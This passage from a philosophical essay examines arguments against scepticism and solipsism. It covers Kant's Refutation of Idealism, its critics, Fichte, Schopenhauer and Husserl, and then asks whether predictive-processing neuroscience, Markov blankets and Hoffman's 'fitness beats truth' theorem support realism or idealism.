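3. This persistent thing can't be one of my representations, which is Kant's word for perceptions, thoughts and the like. My representations keep changing, and I need something distinct from them to determine how they change.
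4. So I can perceive the persistent thing only because there is a thing outside me. Merely representing such a thing would not be enough.
5. So I can be aware of my existence in time only because I perceive actual things in space.

If the only clock I have ever seen loses five minutes a day, I can't discover this by staring at it. I have to compare it with something else, such as the sun. Kant thinks my stream of experience is like the clock. He also uses the sun as an example, since we keep time by its motion relative to objects on the earth.

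Kant argues that I perceive outer things directly, and that I can know my own history only because I do. This reverses Descartes' view that I know my own mind directly and must infer that there are things outside it. Kant agrees with the idealist that this inference would be unreliable, because the cause of my perceptions might lie in me. He still holds that "I am" is certain, but I can't know from it alone what I experienced or when.

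Kant's proof is meant to establish only that inner experience in general requires outer experience in general. He doesn't claim that everything I seem to perceive exists. In his view, dreams and delusions reproduce things that the person once really perceived. To find out whether a particular experience is real, I have to check how well it fits with the rest of my experience.

### Putting memories in order

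It is not obvious why the second step holds, or why I should need the sun to know that one experience came before another. Paul Guyer and Georges Dicker answer that memories rarely come with dates. Guyer contrasts them with a sports broadcast, which can show the time in a corner of the screen.

Vogel (1993), in *The Problem of Self-Knowledge in Kant's "Refutation of Idealism"*, illustrates Guyer's version with a sunset. I am watching the sun go down, and I also have an image of it high overhead. On Guyer's account, I know that the image is a memory and not a daydream because I judge that the sun caused both experiences. Since the sun can't be overhead and on the horizon at once, I must have had them at different times. Dicker (2012), in *Kant's Refutation of Idealism*, defends the same core idea. He thinks that, except in rare cases, I can know the order of my past experiences only by matching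 them with successive states of the external objects that caused them.

A sceptic can reject this at the start by doubting her memory. As Russell pointed out, for all she knows, she came into existence five minutes ago with false memories of a longer past. But the solipsist whom Schwitzgebel and Moore tried to refute trusts her memory back to the start of her inquiry, so she has at least an afternoon of experiences to put in order.

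The claim that memories don't reveal their order also has exceptions. Jonathan Bennett noticed that if I remember hearing someone say "mad", I know that I heard the *m* before the *d*, because otherwise I would remember "dam". Vogel objects more generally that if I remember feeling cold and now feel comfortable, I know that the cold came at another time, because I can't be cold and comfortable at once. I can know this without thinking about anything except myself. But this works better for comparing the past with the present than for comparing two past experiences. If I remember being too hot and being too cold, I can tell that these were at different times but not which came first. Dicker limits his argument to past experiences, so Vogel's objection doesn't defeat it.

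The more serious difficulty is that I might be able to order my experiences in time using only what is in my own mind. In *Causal Refutations of Idealism*, Chignell (2010) imagines a tone that rises slowly in pitch throughout my life, or a voice in my head that counts the seconds from my birth. I could then put my experiences in order by remembering the pitch or number that went with each. Guyer and Dicker reply that nobody's experience contains such a clock. Chignell answers that the proof then depends on an accident of human psychology, whereas Kant thought philosophical proofs must start from necessary truths.

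This is a strong objection to Guyer and Dicker as interpreters of Kant. It matters less to a solipsist who hears no voice counting the seconds, because she still has to explain how she orders her memories. But she has an easier answer, which is that she can order her experiences by the clocks, sunsets and tides she seems to see, whether or not anything lies behind them. If I remember seeing the rock dry with the sun overhead and seeing it under water at dusk, I can infer their order from the pattern even if there is no sea.

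The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Transcendental Arguments* (2009) makes a similar point about Berkeley: tables and suns that exist only as ideas would keep time just as well as material ones. It also questions whether the clock has to persist. If a momentary flash showed me the date and time every second, nothing in my experience would last, but I could still order my memories. I think this is the decisive objection to the proof. To know my own history, I need my experience to follow a regular pattern, and a lawful solipsist already believes that it does.

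### Why couldn't the persistent thing be me?

Even if I need something that persists, Kant still has to explain why it can't be my own mind. Hume said that when he looked within himself, he found only passing perceptions and never a lasting self. Henry Allison thinks Kant held much the same view. But Vogel points out that my perceptions of a table also come and go as I walk round it or look away, so if intermittent perceptions can't reveal a lasting self, they can't reveal a lasting table either.

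Guyer argues instead from causation that whatever acts on me to produce my successive experiences must be distinct from me. Kant had used a similar principle in 1755, when he argued that nothing can bring about a change in itself. Vogel offers the counterexample of a machine that switches itself off when it detects a fault. Chignell offers a mental one, in which thinking of a friend makes him remember a summer they spent together in Scotland. One part of a mind can affect another, so the unknown faculty that worried Descartes could still be producing my experience.

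Guyer's defenders might say that I can't tell the time by a part of me I never notice. That is true, but the hidden part only has to make me seem to see a clock. The proof therefore fails against wide solipsism, since a self-deceiving subject who dreamt up a sun that moved regularly could order her memories as well as anyone.

### Two senses of "outside"

It is also unclear how much Kant wanted to prove, because he was an idealist himself. He believed that space and time are forms of human perception and don't belong to things as they are apart from us. On this view, which he called transcendental idealism, we know things only as they appear to us and know nothing of substance about what they are in themselves.

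Kant distinguishes two meanings of "outside us" in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Transcendental Idealism*. A thing is outside me in the first sense if it is in space, as a rock is, and in the second if it is a thing in itself, distinct from me and independent of how I represent it. Kant thinks rocks are outside me only in the first sense. His *Refutation* is about "objects in space outside me", so on the usual reading it concerns things as they appear, not things in themselves.

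Rocks are still real on this view. Kant calls himself an empirical realist, meaning that objects in space are real for all human experience. He also thinks that they can differ from how they look. A rainbow looks like a coloured band, but scientists find drops of water. For Kant, someone who sees an oar in the water as crooked misperceives it, because a crooked oar wouldn't fit the causal laws that connect our experiences. For Berkeley, that person is wrong only in what they go on to expect. Kant also thought that some things in space are too fine for anyone to perceive. When we see a magnet attract iron filings, he thought, we can know that a magnetic matter pervades all bodies, and that we would perceive it directly if our senses were sharper.

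Kant therefore claims the middle grade of independence for objects in space. The magnetic matter exists whether or not it ever appears in my stream of experience. But he doesn't claim that such objects are independent of every mind. In the first edition of the *Critique*, he says that if we took away the thinking subject, the whole world of bodies would have to disappear. Only things in themselves could have the strongest grade of independence, and he thinks we can't know what they are like.

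Scholars disagree about nearly all of this. The first published review of the *Critique*, in 1782, infuriated Kant by treating him as another Berkeley. The first edition calls bodies a species of my representations, which is hard to reconcile with a proof that requires more than the mere representation of a thing outside me. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Kant's Transcendental Idealism*, Guyer thinks Kant ultimately wanted to prove that some objects exist without depending on the self at all, and managed it only in later notes. If so, his aim was more ambitious, but the seeming clock is just as much of a problem for it.

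### Must there be a world, or must I only believe in one?

In *The Bounds of Sense* (1966), P. F. Strawson tried to keep the best of Kant's reasoning without the idealism. He argued that to think of an experience as mine, I must be able to think of it *as* an experience, and so distinguish how things seem to me from how they are. That distinction is possible only if I experience objects that don't depend on me, so he concluded that a self-conscious being must experience such objects. Davidson later made a similar argument from our ability to be surprised.

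Stroud's 1968 objection, which Ludwig used against Davidson, applies to all these arguments. Suppose Strawson is right that I couldn't be self-conscious without distinguishing how things are from how they seem. To make that distinction, I only have to *believe* that there are independent objects, or have experiences as if there were. The objects don't have to exist. In later work quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stroud says that we would have to cross a "bridge of necessity" from facts about how we think to facts about a world that doesn't depend on our thinking.

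The two obvious ways to close the gap are the verification principle and idealism. Someone who accepts the verification principle says that it makes no sense to suppose that the world might be undetectably absent. An idealist says that the world just is how things appear to us or how we think of them. But either view would answer the sceptic without a transcendental argument, so Stroud concludes that the argument is either too weak or unnecessary.

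In his last version of Kant's proof, Dicker avoids begging the question against someone who doubts her memory by starting from the claim that I *seem* to be able to put my experiences in order. This weakens his conclusion, which is now that I *conceive* of some of them as effects of objects I perceive. Chignell observes that a sceptic can accept this, since she never denied that people think of the sun as real.

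Stroud's objection has a weak point too. He accepts that thinking in one way can require us to think in another, and he doesn't explain why we can know about necessary connections between thoughts but not between thoughts and the world. A few philosophers still think we can know about both. *Rejecting the Plea for Modesty* (de Sá Pereira, 2022), for example, defends a new version of Kant's proof. But anyone who claims that a connection is necessary has to show that it is, and I don't think Kant has, since a sun that only seemed to exist would do everything his proof needs.

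### Beliefs we can't give up

Strawson eventually accepted that he could prove only what we must believe, and argued that this is enough. Following Hume and Wittgenstein, he held that some beliefs are so basic to human thought that no argument can dislodge them. Doubts about them are "idle", and we neither can nor need to answer them. Transcendental arguments are still useful for identifying these beliefs and explaining how the rest of our thinking depends on them.

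Stroud himself came to defend a similar position. He thinks that a belief in lasting objects may be indispensable to anyone who thinks of an independent world. The belief would also be invulnerable in the sense that I could never discover that people hold it and are wrong, because to attribute beliefs to them, I would already have to believe in a world that they live in. But he allows that the belief might be false.

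Being unable to give up a belief may sometimes be a reason to hold it. A gambler who can't shake the conviction that his luck will turn has no better grounds for it as a result, but losing it would leave the rest of his beliefs intact. If Strawson is right, I couldn't give up my belief in a world without also losing the distinction between how things are and how they seem, which the sceptic needs to state her doubt. It would then be odd to criticise me for failing to suspend a belief that nobody could suspend and go on thinking.

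This is a good defence against the charge of being unreasonable, but it doesn't settle whether there is a world. The reply is only that I will go on believing in one either way. Mark Sacks objects that once I admit the belief might be false, I also lose some confidence that I am justified in holding it. The reply also assumes that nobody can do without the belief. A narrow solipsist says she does, and we can't dismiss her just by calling her insincere.

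Robert Stern, in a paper also called *Transcendental Arguments*, recommends that philosophers settle for modest arguments, which establish only how things must appear to us or what we must believe. He thinks these can still defeat a sceptic who says that our beliefs fail by our own ordinary standards. Such a sceptic may complain that I infer other people's minds from a single case, my own. If I can be self-conscious only if other people appear to me as persons, my belief in their minds comes from how they appear to me, not from a bad inference. But a sceptic who asks whether these appearances are *true* can accept everything Stern says.

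### Fichte's check

Kant said that things in themselves affect us, although we can know nothing about them. J. G. Fichte thought this was indefensible. In the system he first published in 1794–95, he starts from the self, which he calls the "I", and tries to explain experience without any outside cause.

Fichte says that the I "posits" itself and its world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Johann Gottlieb Fichte*, to posit something is only to be aware of it, not to create it. The I can't become aware of itself without also discovering a limit that it didn't produce. Fichte calls this discovery an *Anstoss*, usually translated as "check", though the German word can mean an impetus or a stumbling block. The I is aware of the check first as a feeling, then as a sensation, then as the intuition of a thing, and finally through a concept. This process is mostly unconscious,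 and by the end I am aware of an object, such as a rock, which I posit to explain to myself why I am limited.

Fichte's account allows for surprise. He thinks philosophy can establish that any world I experience must have space, time and causes, but not that the rock will be grey or wet. I have to discover such things.

The source of the check is harder to identify. Ternent (2022), in *Any Colour You Like*, compares the check to the edge of a circle, which seems to belong both to the circle and to what surrounds it, or perhaps to neither. Daniel Breazeale thinks the check is a feeling that I don't freely produce. Gabriel Gottlieb objects that a feeling would determine the I from outside, and suggests that the check is the I's task of limiting itself. Ternent makes the check part of the I from the start. On all these readings, Fichte avoids saying that a foreign object causes the check.

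The check therefore gives me only something independent of my will. It could come from Descartes's unknown faculty, or have no cause at all. Fichte isn't a solipsist, however. In his *Foundations of Natural Right* (1797), he argues that I can become aware of myself as a free agent only if another rational being summons me to act freely, as a parent or teacher might. This may be how children learn that they are free. But Stroud would ask whether I need a real summons or only an experience that I take for one, and Fichte's argument seems to require only the experience.

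### Schopenhauer's fortress

Arthur Schopenhauer agreed with Kant that the world we perceive is only appearance, and he began *The World as Will and Representation* (1818) with the sentence "The world is my representation." He saw that this invites solipsism, which he called theoretical egoism, and he admitted that no proof can refute it. But he thought that only a madman could seriously believe it, and that such a person would need a cure more than a refutation. He compared the view to a small border fortress that nobody can capture but whose garrison can never leave, so an army can safely march past it.

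The comparison fits a solipsist, because she can't consistently try to convince other people. It doesn't fit a sceptic, who only asks what entitles me to believe in anything more, and can ask that wherever I go.

Schopenhauer had a reason for thinking that other things are more than my representations. I know my own body in two ways, from outside as an object like any other and from inside as will, when I want something or make an effort. If every other object were only a representation, my body would be the only exception. He thought it more reasonable to suppose that everything else has an inner side too.

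The argument generalises from one case, my own body, and I did not choose that case at random. If only one body had an inner side, whoever asked the question would always find that it was their own. So finding that my body has an inner side is weaker evidence about other bodies than it first appears, though it does seem arrogant to think that I am the only exception.

### Husserl's ball

Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, set aside the question of whether the world exists and instead described how experience presents it to us. His account is the closest of these to the argument from prediction error, because he thought all perception involves anticipation.

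I never see the whole of a thing at once. When I look at a ball, I see the front and anticipate the back, usually without thinking about it. The physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz had described perception as unconscious inference, but Husserl denied that I infer the back of the ball. Suppose the front is red and round, and I expect the rest to be the same. I turn the ball and find that the back is green and dented. My anticipation was wrong, and I also revise my beliefs about the past, since I now think the back was already green while I was looking at the front.

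For Husserl, to experience something as a real object is to have anticipations of this kind, most of which later experience fulfils. He says that consciousness "constitutes" the object, meaning that the object comes to count as real for me through such experiences, not that I manufacture it. The process includes disappointed anticipations. When the ball turns out to be green, I correct one belief about it while many others still hold, including my belief that there is a ball.

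This describes ordinary error better than Peirce's shock does, because it explains why my kitchen wall seems external even when it doesn't surprise me. The wall always has a back that I haven't seen. But Husserl didn't think this proves anything about a world beyond experience. In his *Ideas* (1913), he imagines that my anticipations start to fail everywhere, until nothing I see fits with anything else. There would then be no world for me, but my consciousness would go on. So although each ordinary error takes a world for granted, no amount of successful anticipation guarantees that the world will stay coherent.

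### Does the Fifth Meditation escape solipsism?

For Husserl, being objective means being there for everyone, so a ball that only I could ever perceive would not be objective. But if everything I experience gets its meaning from my own consciousness, other people seem to be only patterns in my experience. Husserl tackles this problem in the fifth of his *Cartesian Meditations* (1931).

He begins by setting aside everything in his experience that refers to other minds. Books and tools, for example, lose their usual meaning, because other people made them for a purpose. He still perceives physical things. One of them is his own body, the only one in which he feels sensations and the only one he can move just by deciding to.

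Then another body appears that looks and behaves much like his. He immediately takes it, Husserl thinks, for a living body with experiences of its own. Husserl calls this "pairing" and denies that it is an inference. Similarly, a child who has once understood what scissors are for will see the next pair as scissors at a glance, without comparing it with the first.

I can never have another person's experiences. If I did, they would be mine, and she would be part of me. I can only test my belief that she has a mind by anticipating what she will do, and the belief keeps being confirmed as long as her behaviour continues to make sense. Years earlier, Husserl had described meeting a lady on the stairs of a waxworks who turned out to be a wax figure. A real woman would have continued to behave like a person.

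Finally, I take it that she sees the same ball from over there, much as I would if I stood in her place. The ball is now there for both of us. Husserl thinks this is how I come to experience an objective world, and that I must experience other people first.

Critics have doubted several of these steps. Alfred Schutz, who otherwise admired Husserl, pointed out that I know my own body mostly by feeling it from inside and other bodies by seeing them from outside. My body and other bodies are therefore less alike in my experience than pairing requires. A mirror would help by showing me my body from outside, but I would first have to recognise the body in it as mine.

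The larger problem is that a convincing imitation would pass Husserl's test. A hidden part of my mind could produce a woman whose behaviour made sense for forty years. Husserl explains what it is like to experience someone as another person, which leaves open whether anyone is there, as Stroud's objection would lead us to expect. So the Fifth Meditation doesn't refute solipsism. Husserl himself said he was only clarifying what the world means to us before we do any philosophy.

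Husserl does answer a different charge, that anyone who starts from consciousness must end up a solipsist. He says that I experience other people from the start as having experiences I can't have, and nothing in his method forces me to reinterpret them as parts of myself. If they are what they seem to be, the ball exists whether or not it appears in my stream of experience. But Husserl takes "objective" to mean "there for everyone", so even a rock on Mars is objective only as something that some subject could perceive. He never claims that the rock would exist if minds were impossible.

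## Does the science of the predicting brain help or harm the case?

Many neuroscientists think brains work much as the argument from prediction error describes. According to their theory, predictive processing, a brain predicts the signals it is about to get from the senses and adjusts itself when the predictions fail. The theory seems to support the view that failed expectations point to something beyond consciousness, but one of its leading philosophical defenders concludes from it that nobody can rule out a deceiving demon, and another philosopher finds idealism in it.

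### Helmholtz's unconscious inferences

The theory goes back to Hermann von Helmholtz, whose view of perception Husserl rejected. If I close my eyes and press gently on the outer corner of one of them, I see a spot of light near my nose. My finger has stimulated the outer part of the retina, which light normally reaches from the direction of the nose. So I see light, the usual cause of the stimulation, in its usual place, even though I know there is none there. Helmholtz thought all perception works like this. He called the process unconscious inference, because we learn what usually causes a sensation and then perceive that cause without noticing that we have drawn a conclusion.

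He also thought that sensations are signs of things and don't have to resemble them, just as the word "red" doesn't have to be red. The same cause only has to produce the same sign in the same circumstances, because regular patterns among the signs will then correspond to regular patterns among the causes.

In *The Facts of Perception*, an 1878 speech in Berlin, Helmholtz said that every movement that changes how things look is an experiment. When I walk round a table, I test whether I have understood the laws that connect what I do with what I see. But he did not think these experiments could prove there is a table. He found it implausible that life is a dream, but saw no way to refute even an extreme idealist who believed it. He called realism the simplest hypothesis, very widely tested and useful as a guide to action, but still a hypothesis. This is an inference to the best explanation,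 made more than thirty years before Russell's, and like Russell's it doesn't explain why the simplest hypothesis should be true.

### How a brain could learn from its errors

On an older account of vision, the brain builds its picture of the world from the bottom up, detecting edges, then shapes, then objects. On the predictive account, the brain already has a model of what usually causes its input, and uses that model to predict the input. "Predicts" here means only that activity in one layer of the brain comes to anticipate activity in the layer below. Predictions pass down through the layers, and the differences between predicted and actual input pass up.

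Jakob Hohwy (2017), in *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon*, gives the example of hearing a train. If a train is causing the sound, it should get louder and then fade. Suppose that before I listen more closely, the chance that the rumble outside is a train is 30%, and the chance that it is thunder is 70%. A train would produce a steadily growing sound 80% of the time, and thunder only 10% of the time. If the sound does grow steadily, Bayes's rule gives the new probability of a train:

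(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = about 0.77

No brain could do this sum for every possible cause of every sound. According to the theory, the brain gets roughly the same result by repeatedly adjusting its model to reduce its errors over the long run. It also gives more weight to errors when the signal is reliable, so an unexpected shape should matter less in fog than on a clear day.

A brain can also reduce an error by acting. If it predicts the feeling of a raised arm while the arm hangs down, it can keep the prediction and let reflexes lift the arm until the prediction comes true. The neuroscientist Karl Friston extends this idea to all living things in his free energy principle. An organism survives by staying within a limited range of states, such as a safe range of body temperatures, and Friston thinks it does so by minimising a quantity called free energy. Under certain assumptions,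 free energy is the organism's long-term average prediction error.

The argument from prediction error relies on mistakes I notice, as when I expect a dry rock and see water. I don't notice the errors this theory describes. When my visual system mispredicts the edge of a cup for a fraction of a second, I notice only the cup. Daniel Munro, in *Perceiving as Knowing in the Predictive Mind*, points out that on this theory people are never conscious of raw stimulation, only of what their brains infer from it. So the theory may explain how I learned the rhythm of the tide, but it doesn't give me any new surprises to cite as evidence.

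The science of the predicting brain does make one feature of the self-deceiving subject more familiar. If the theory is right, an unconscious process already generates much of what I experience, and my senses mainly correct it. But a self-deceiving subject has no senses to correct its predictions. One hidden part of such a mind would have to make the predictions and another supply the errors, and the second part would have to keep the tides and the prime numbers consistent by itself.

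### The guard and the lamp

Hohwy's sceptical argument uses a statistical idea called a Markov blanket, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988. A Markov blanket is a set of states that separates an inside from an outside, so that once I know the blanket's states, learning about the outside doesn't help me predict the inside, and vice versa.

Imagine a guard in a windowless room beside a river. A lamp in the room is meant to come on when the river is high. It does so nine times in ten, but it also comes on one time in ten when the river is low. The guard is worried 80% of the time when the lamp is on and 5% of the time when it is off. If all I know is that the river is high, the chance that she is worried is 72.5%. If all I know is that it is low, the chance is 12.5%. So the river tells me a good deal about the guard. But if I already know that the lamp is on, the chance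 is 80% whatever the river is doing:

P(worried | lamp on, river high) = P(worried | lamp on, river low) = 0.8

The lamp is therefore a Markov blanket between the guard and the river. If she also has a lever that opens a sluice gate and lowers the water, she can affect the river, but only through the lever. The lamp and the lever then form the blanket together. In Hohwy's picture, a brain is like the guard. The states of the sense organs are its lamp, and the signals that drive its muscles are its lever.

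### Burglars, hoaxers and demons

In an earlier paper, *The self-evidencing brain*, Hohwy uses an example to show what he thinks follows for knowledge. I look out one morning and see a footprint in the snow. The best explanation I can think of is a burglar, so I come to believe there was one, and if anyone asks for my evidence, I point to the footprint. There is nothing wrong with this. But suppose someone suggests that hoaxers made the footprint to fool me. I can't reply that there was a burglar, because the footprint is my only reason for thinking so. I need independent evidence, such as a broken lock.

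I may find independent evidence of what made a single footprint, such as a broken lock. I can't do the same for my sensory input as a whole, because the lock is part of that input, and I would have to "crawl outside" my own brain to find anything independent of it. Hohwy concludes that a brain can't tell whether its input comes from trains and houses or from a demon, and that anyone who accepts predictive processing has to accept scepticism too.

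Hohwy is right that a brain can't exclude the demon. But he also says that perceptual beliefs are never justified, because the evidence can't exclude their being false. This is Descartes's demand for certainty, and it fits poorly with a theory about probabilities. As with the twenty predictions about the tide, input that both hypotheses predict leaves the odds unchanged, so if an ordinary world was much more probable than a demon to begin with, it still is. Hohwy describes predictive processing as a form of inference to the best explanation, so he should at least consider whether the demon is a worse explanation than an ordinary world.

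A sceptic will then ask what justifies the starting odds. In *Models, Brains, and Scientific Realism*, Fabio Sterpetti points to a dilemma that Hohwy himself had stated. If nothing constrains a brain's inferences, there is no difference between a right inference and a wrong one. If something does, then either that constraint already depends on perceiving the world correctly, which leads to a circle or a regress, or it doesn't, and there is again no difference between right and wrong. A natural answer is that evolution gave our ancestors roughly correct assumptions, since creatures with wildly wrong ones died. Sterpetti objects that natural selection favours survival and not truth as such, so this answer assumes the link between survival and truth that it needs to establish.

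### What a demon would have to do

Hohwy later argued that action limits how a demon can deceive me. If I predict the feeling of my arm going up and the demon doesn't supply it, my prediction errors grow. I can revise my model for a while, but according to the free energy principle, an organism whose errors keep growing eventually dies. A demon who wants to go on deceiving me must therefore respond to what I do. Hohwy compares the demon and me to two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam. Christiaan Huygens found in the seventeenth century that such clocks come to swing in time with each other.

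He thinks it follows that I can know something about what lies beyond the blanket even if a demon is there. On his account, my idea of an arm is the idea of something with a certain role. For example, it is likely to go up when friends are near, and less likely to when I am tired or carrying something heavy. If my predictions about arms keep succeeding, something out there must play that role, whether it is an arm or, in the demon's world, some part of the demon's machinery. In that world I would be ignorant of the demon's motives but right about how many things are related.

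This helps against one kind of demon, and it supports Chalmers's suggestion that most of my beliefs could survive the discovery that I live in a simulation. But the threat of death matters only if the demon's victim is a living organism. Descartes's demon might be deceiving a mind with no body, and biology gives us no reason to think such a mind would die if its expectations stopped coming true.

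Hohwy also sets some cases aside. In one, a demon happens to guess what I expect, and in another, a demon knows in advance everything I will do. In a third, which he calls solipsistic, my actions cause my sensations directly. A lawful solipsist believes something close to this, because she thinks that trying to raise an arm leads directly to the feeling of a raised arm, by a law of experience. So Hohwy assumes that there are things beyond my consciousness, and his argument shows what I could know about them if there are.

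### Does acting put us in touch with the world?

Hohwy's critics complain that he makes the mind sound like a prisoner. Andy Clark's *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* (2017) mainly objects that there are too many blankets. Each cell in my body has one, as do my organs and my body as a whole, and which one matters depends on what we are trying to explain. Blankets also change over time. A caterpillar remains the same living thing when it becomes a butterfly, though hardly any of its boundaries stay the same. Glasses and hearing implants change the point at which evidence reaches a person. Clark thinks that even a notebook can become part of someone's mind if they rely on it as others rely on memory.

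In *The Markov Blanketed Mind*, Michael Kirchhoff and Julian Kiverstein want to draw the Markov blanket around the whole acting animal, sometimes including its tools. They give the example of a spider, whose web extends the surface with which it senses its prey. They add that such a boundary exists only because the animal keeps interacting with what lies outside it.

These are good reasons not to identify the mind with whatever lies inside the skull, but they don't rule out the demon. If my mind includes my notebook, a demon can fake the notebook and everything beyond it. Clark grants that if the signals at his senses were the same, he couldn't know whether he was in a vat. He doesn't think this matters much, because a person in a vat would still count on her fingers and stick notes to her desk. Like Chalmers, he thinks the fingers and the notes would be real, whatever ultimately produced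 them.

Michael Anderson makes a more ambitious attempt in *Of Bayes and Bullets*, his reply to Hohwy and Clark. He begins by noting that gunners use Bayes's rule to aim artillery. A targeting computer can apply the rule without believing anything, so a brain's use of the rule doesn't show that the brain contains hypotheses about a hidden world. The brain might only be adjusting the body's behaviour to its surroundings.

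Anderson also objects to Hohwy's picture of someone in a dark, sealed house trying to work out what is tapping on the outside. Real perceivers walk about, turn their heads and pick things up, and they learn far more about the shape of things from how their view changes as they move than they could from one still image. Events in my nerves come between me and the rock, but it doesn't follow that I perceive only those events. If I perceived only the nearest cause, I wouldn't perceive my nerves either, just the chemicals at the last gap between two cells. Anderson adds that he has physical access to air, food and solid ground, and asks why he shouldn't have perceptual access to them too.

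The point about nerves is a good one. A telescope comes between an astronomer and Saturn, but she sees Saturn and not the telescope. So the science doesn't support the idea that I can perceive only what is inside my head. But the point about movement doesn't help against a sceptic, because a machine that fed me the right changes whenever I seemed to turn my head would give me the same rich information. Anderson foresees the complaint that he is assuming he really is in the world, breathing air. He answers that a sceptic who forbids this assumption is herself assuming what she has to show. He also says openly that he asserts without argument that the realists won the old debate. That may be a reasonable way to do cognitive science, but it gives someone who starts from her own experience no new reason to believe in a world outside it.

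### Whose boundary is it?

I described the guard's lamp as a Markov blanket, but perhaps it is one only because I left something out. If the guard can also feel the wall tremble when the river is high, the lamp alone no longer separates her from the river, and I have to add the trembling wall to the blanket. Whether a set of states counts as a blanket therefore depends on which states I include in the model.

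In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2020), Jelle Bruineberg, Krzysztof Dolega and colleagues accuse writers on the free energy principle of overlooking this. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are tools for working with a statistical model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries between a living thing and its surroundings. Scientists have good evidence for using Pearl blankets, but these can support few philosophical conclusions. Friston blankets could show where a mind ends, but only with strong theoretical assumptions. Manuel Baltieri (2021), a co-author, says in a summary that drawing metaphysical conclusions from blankets requires extra metaphysical premises.

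Some commentators thought the paper drew too sharp a line between the two kinds of blanket. Anil Seth, Tomasz Korbak and Alexander Tschantz (2022) accept the warning in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, but think there is a continuum between a useful tool and a real boundary. A harsher commentary, *There is no "inference within a model"*, denies that either kind of blanket can settle whether the mind depends only on what is inside it.

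If Bruineberg and colleagues are right, Hohwy can't use the mathematics of Markov blankets to prove that minds are shut off from the world. But he may not need it, because neither the burglar example nor the underdetermination argument depends on Markov blankets. The underdetermination argument is old, and describing it in terms of blankets makes it sound like a discovery about brains.

### Westerhoff's three principles

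Jan Westerhoff draws a different lesson from the same science. In *Idealist implications of contemporary science* (2023), he treats idealism as a family of views that share three principles:

- Representation: we never meet the world directly, only through representations of it.
- Formation: the structure of our minds does a great deal to shape how the world appears to us.
- Non-correspondence: there is no world of mind-independent objects behind our representations that matches them even in broad outline.

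He finds all three in predictive processing, as well as in QBism. The Markov blanket supplies the first, because everything a brain works with is on its own side of the blanket. For the second, he points to what researchers call hyperpriors, very general assumptions that a brain needs before it can choose among endless possible predictions. One is that two things can't be in the same place at once. He compares these assumptions with space and time in Kant's philosophy.

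A realist can accept both of these principles, as Westerhoff himself says. A cautious realist could hold that our minds colour our experience but that we can still work out the basic structure of what lies behind it. Westerhoff's case for idealism therefore depends on non-correspondence, which most researchers seem to reject. They say that hidden causes affect our senses and one another, and follow patterns that a brain learns to track.

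Westerhoff has two answers. First, supporters of predictive processing treat probabilities as degrees of belief, so the probabilities belong to the model and not to the world. Second, the idea of a cause is also part of the model, and we have no right to apply it to whatever lies outside. The first answer proves too little, because a forecaster's 70% confidence in rain is in her head even though the clouds are outside it. The second answer follows if we already agree with Kant that causation applies only to appearances. Someone who doesn't will reply that the theory can explain my errors only by saying that something outside me produced an input I hadn't predicted.

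Even if Westerhoff is right, his principles don't imply that everything is mental. On one version of non-correspondence, which he calls noumenalism, there is a world behind our representations, but we can say nothing else about it. Such a world might well be independent of every mind. On the other version, limitationism, it makes no sense even to say that such a world exists. An idealist who accepts limitationism can't say whether anything is independent of every mind, because on her view the question has no meaning.

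### Fitness and truth

Donald Hoffman thinks a theorem that he and his colleagues call "fitness beats truth" supports non-correspondence and his comparison of the senses to computer icons. They imagine two kinds of creature that compete for resources and get the same information from their senses. One kind works out the most probable state of the world and acts on that. The other ignores the state of the world and picks whatever has the highest expected payoff.

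Suppose a creature has to choose between a dark pool and a pale one. Sixty percent of dark pools contain good water, worth 5 points, and the rest contain bad water, worth nothing. Pale pools are always worth 4. A truth-seeking creature concludes that the dark pool most probably contains good water, expects 5 points and drinks from it. This choice earns 3 points on average. A fitness-seeking creature compares the dark pool's average of 3 with the pale pool's 4 and drinks from the pale pool. Over many generations, its descendants come to dominate the population.

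The theorem concerns all possible ways of assigning payoffs and probabilities to states of the world. If a creature can have *n* different perceptual experiences, the probability that the fitness-seeking strategy does strictly better is at least

(*n* − 3) / (*n* − 1)

This is 80% for 11 experiences and 98% for 101. Hoffman concludes that evolution has almost certainly given us senses that guide useful behaviour and hide what the world is like. He even thinks space is part of the interface. On his view, we see things in three dimensions because this repeats some of the information about fitness, which makes errors easier to correct.

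The result depends heavily on its assumptions. As Westerhoff notes, it holds when payoffs don't simply rise with the amount of a resource. This is often so, since too much water can kill, as can too little. But the truth-seeking creature in the example is also oddly handicapped, because it notices that the pool is probably good and then forgets the 40% chance that it isn't. An accurate perceiver who remembered the odds would choose the pale pool too. The theorem also gives equal weight to every way of assigning payoffs, including ones in which payoffs have no connection with the structure of the world.

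Many critics object that real animals use the same senses for many purposes. I may drink water today and need to cross, boil or swim in it tomorrow, and a sense tuned to the payoff from only one of these uses would fail me for the others. In simulations that Marlene Berke and colleagues published in 2022, creatures tended to evolve more accurate perception when the same senses had to serve many goals. This seems the best objection to the theorem as an account of human beings, whose goals change often.

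The theorem doesn't support solipsism. An interface must be to something, and creatures that compete for payoffs need a world to supply them. Hoffman assumes that something exists beyond my consciousness and challenges only my confidence that I know what it is like.

### Can a theory about brains cast doubt on brains?

All these arguments start from facts about brains, sense organs or evolution. People learned those facts by looking at things such as brain scans, fossils and the beaks of finches. If the arguments show that looking at things can't tell us what the world is like, they seem to undermine their own evidence.

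Westerhoff raises this point against both sides of the dispute about Markov blankets. Hohwy puts the mind inside the skull, while Clark says it can extend into notebooks. But on the theory they share, skulls, notebooks and brains are all things that a brain infers from its input. It would be strange if the inferred skull matched the real one while the inferred notebook might be a demon's trick. Hohwy agrees that the brain is itself a hidden cause.

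A sceptic can reply that she is only borrowing the realist's science to see where it leads. If the science is true, she can argue, we are brains behind a boundary and can't know that it is true, and if it is false, we don't know it either. But this works only if the first claim is correct, and Hohwy's argument supports at most the conclusion that a brain can't be *certain* what causes its input. That leaves room for us to know the science is true without being certain of it, so the science doesn't undermine itself.

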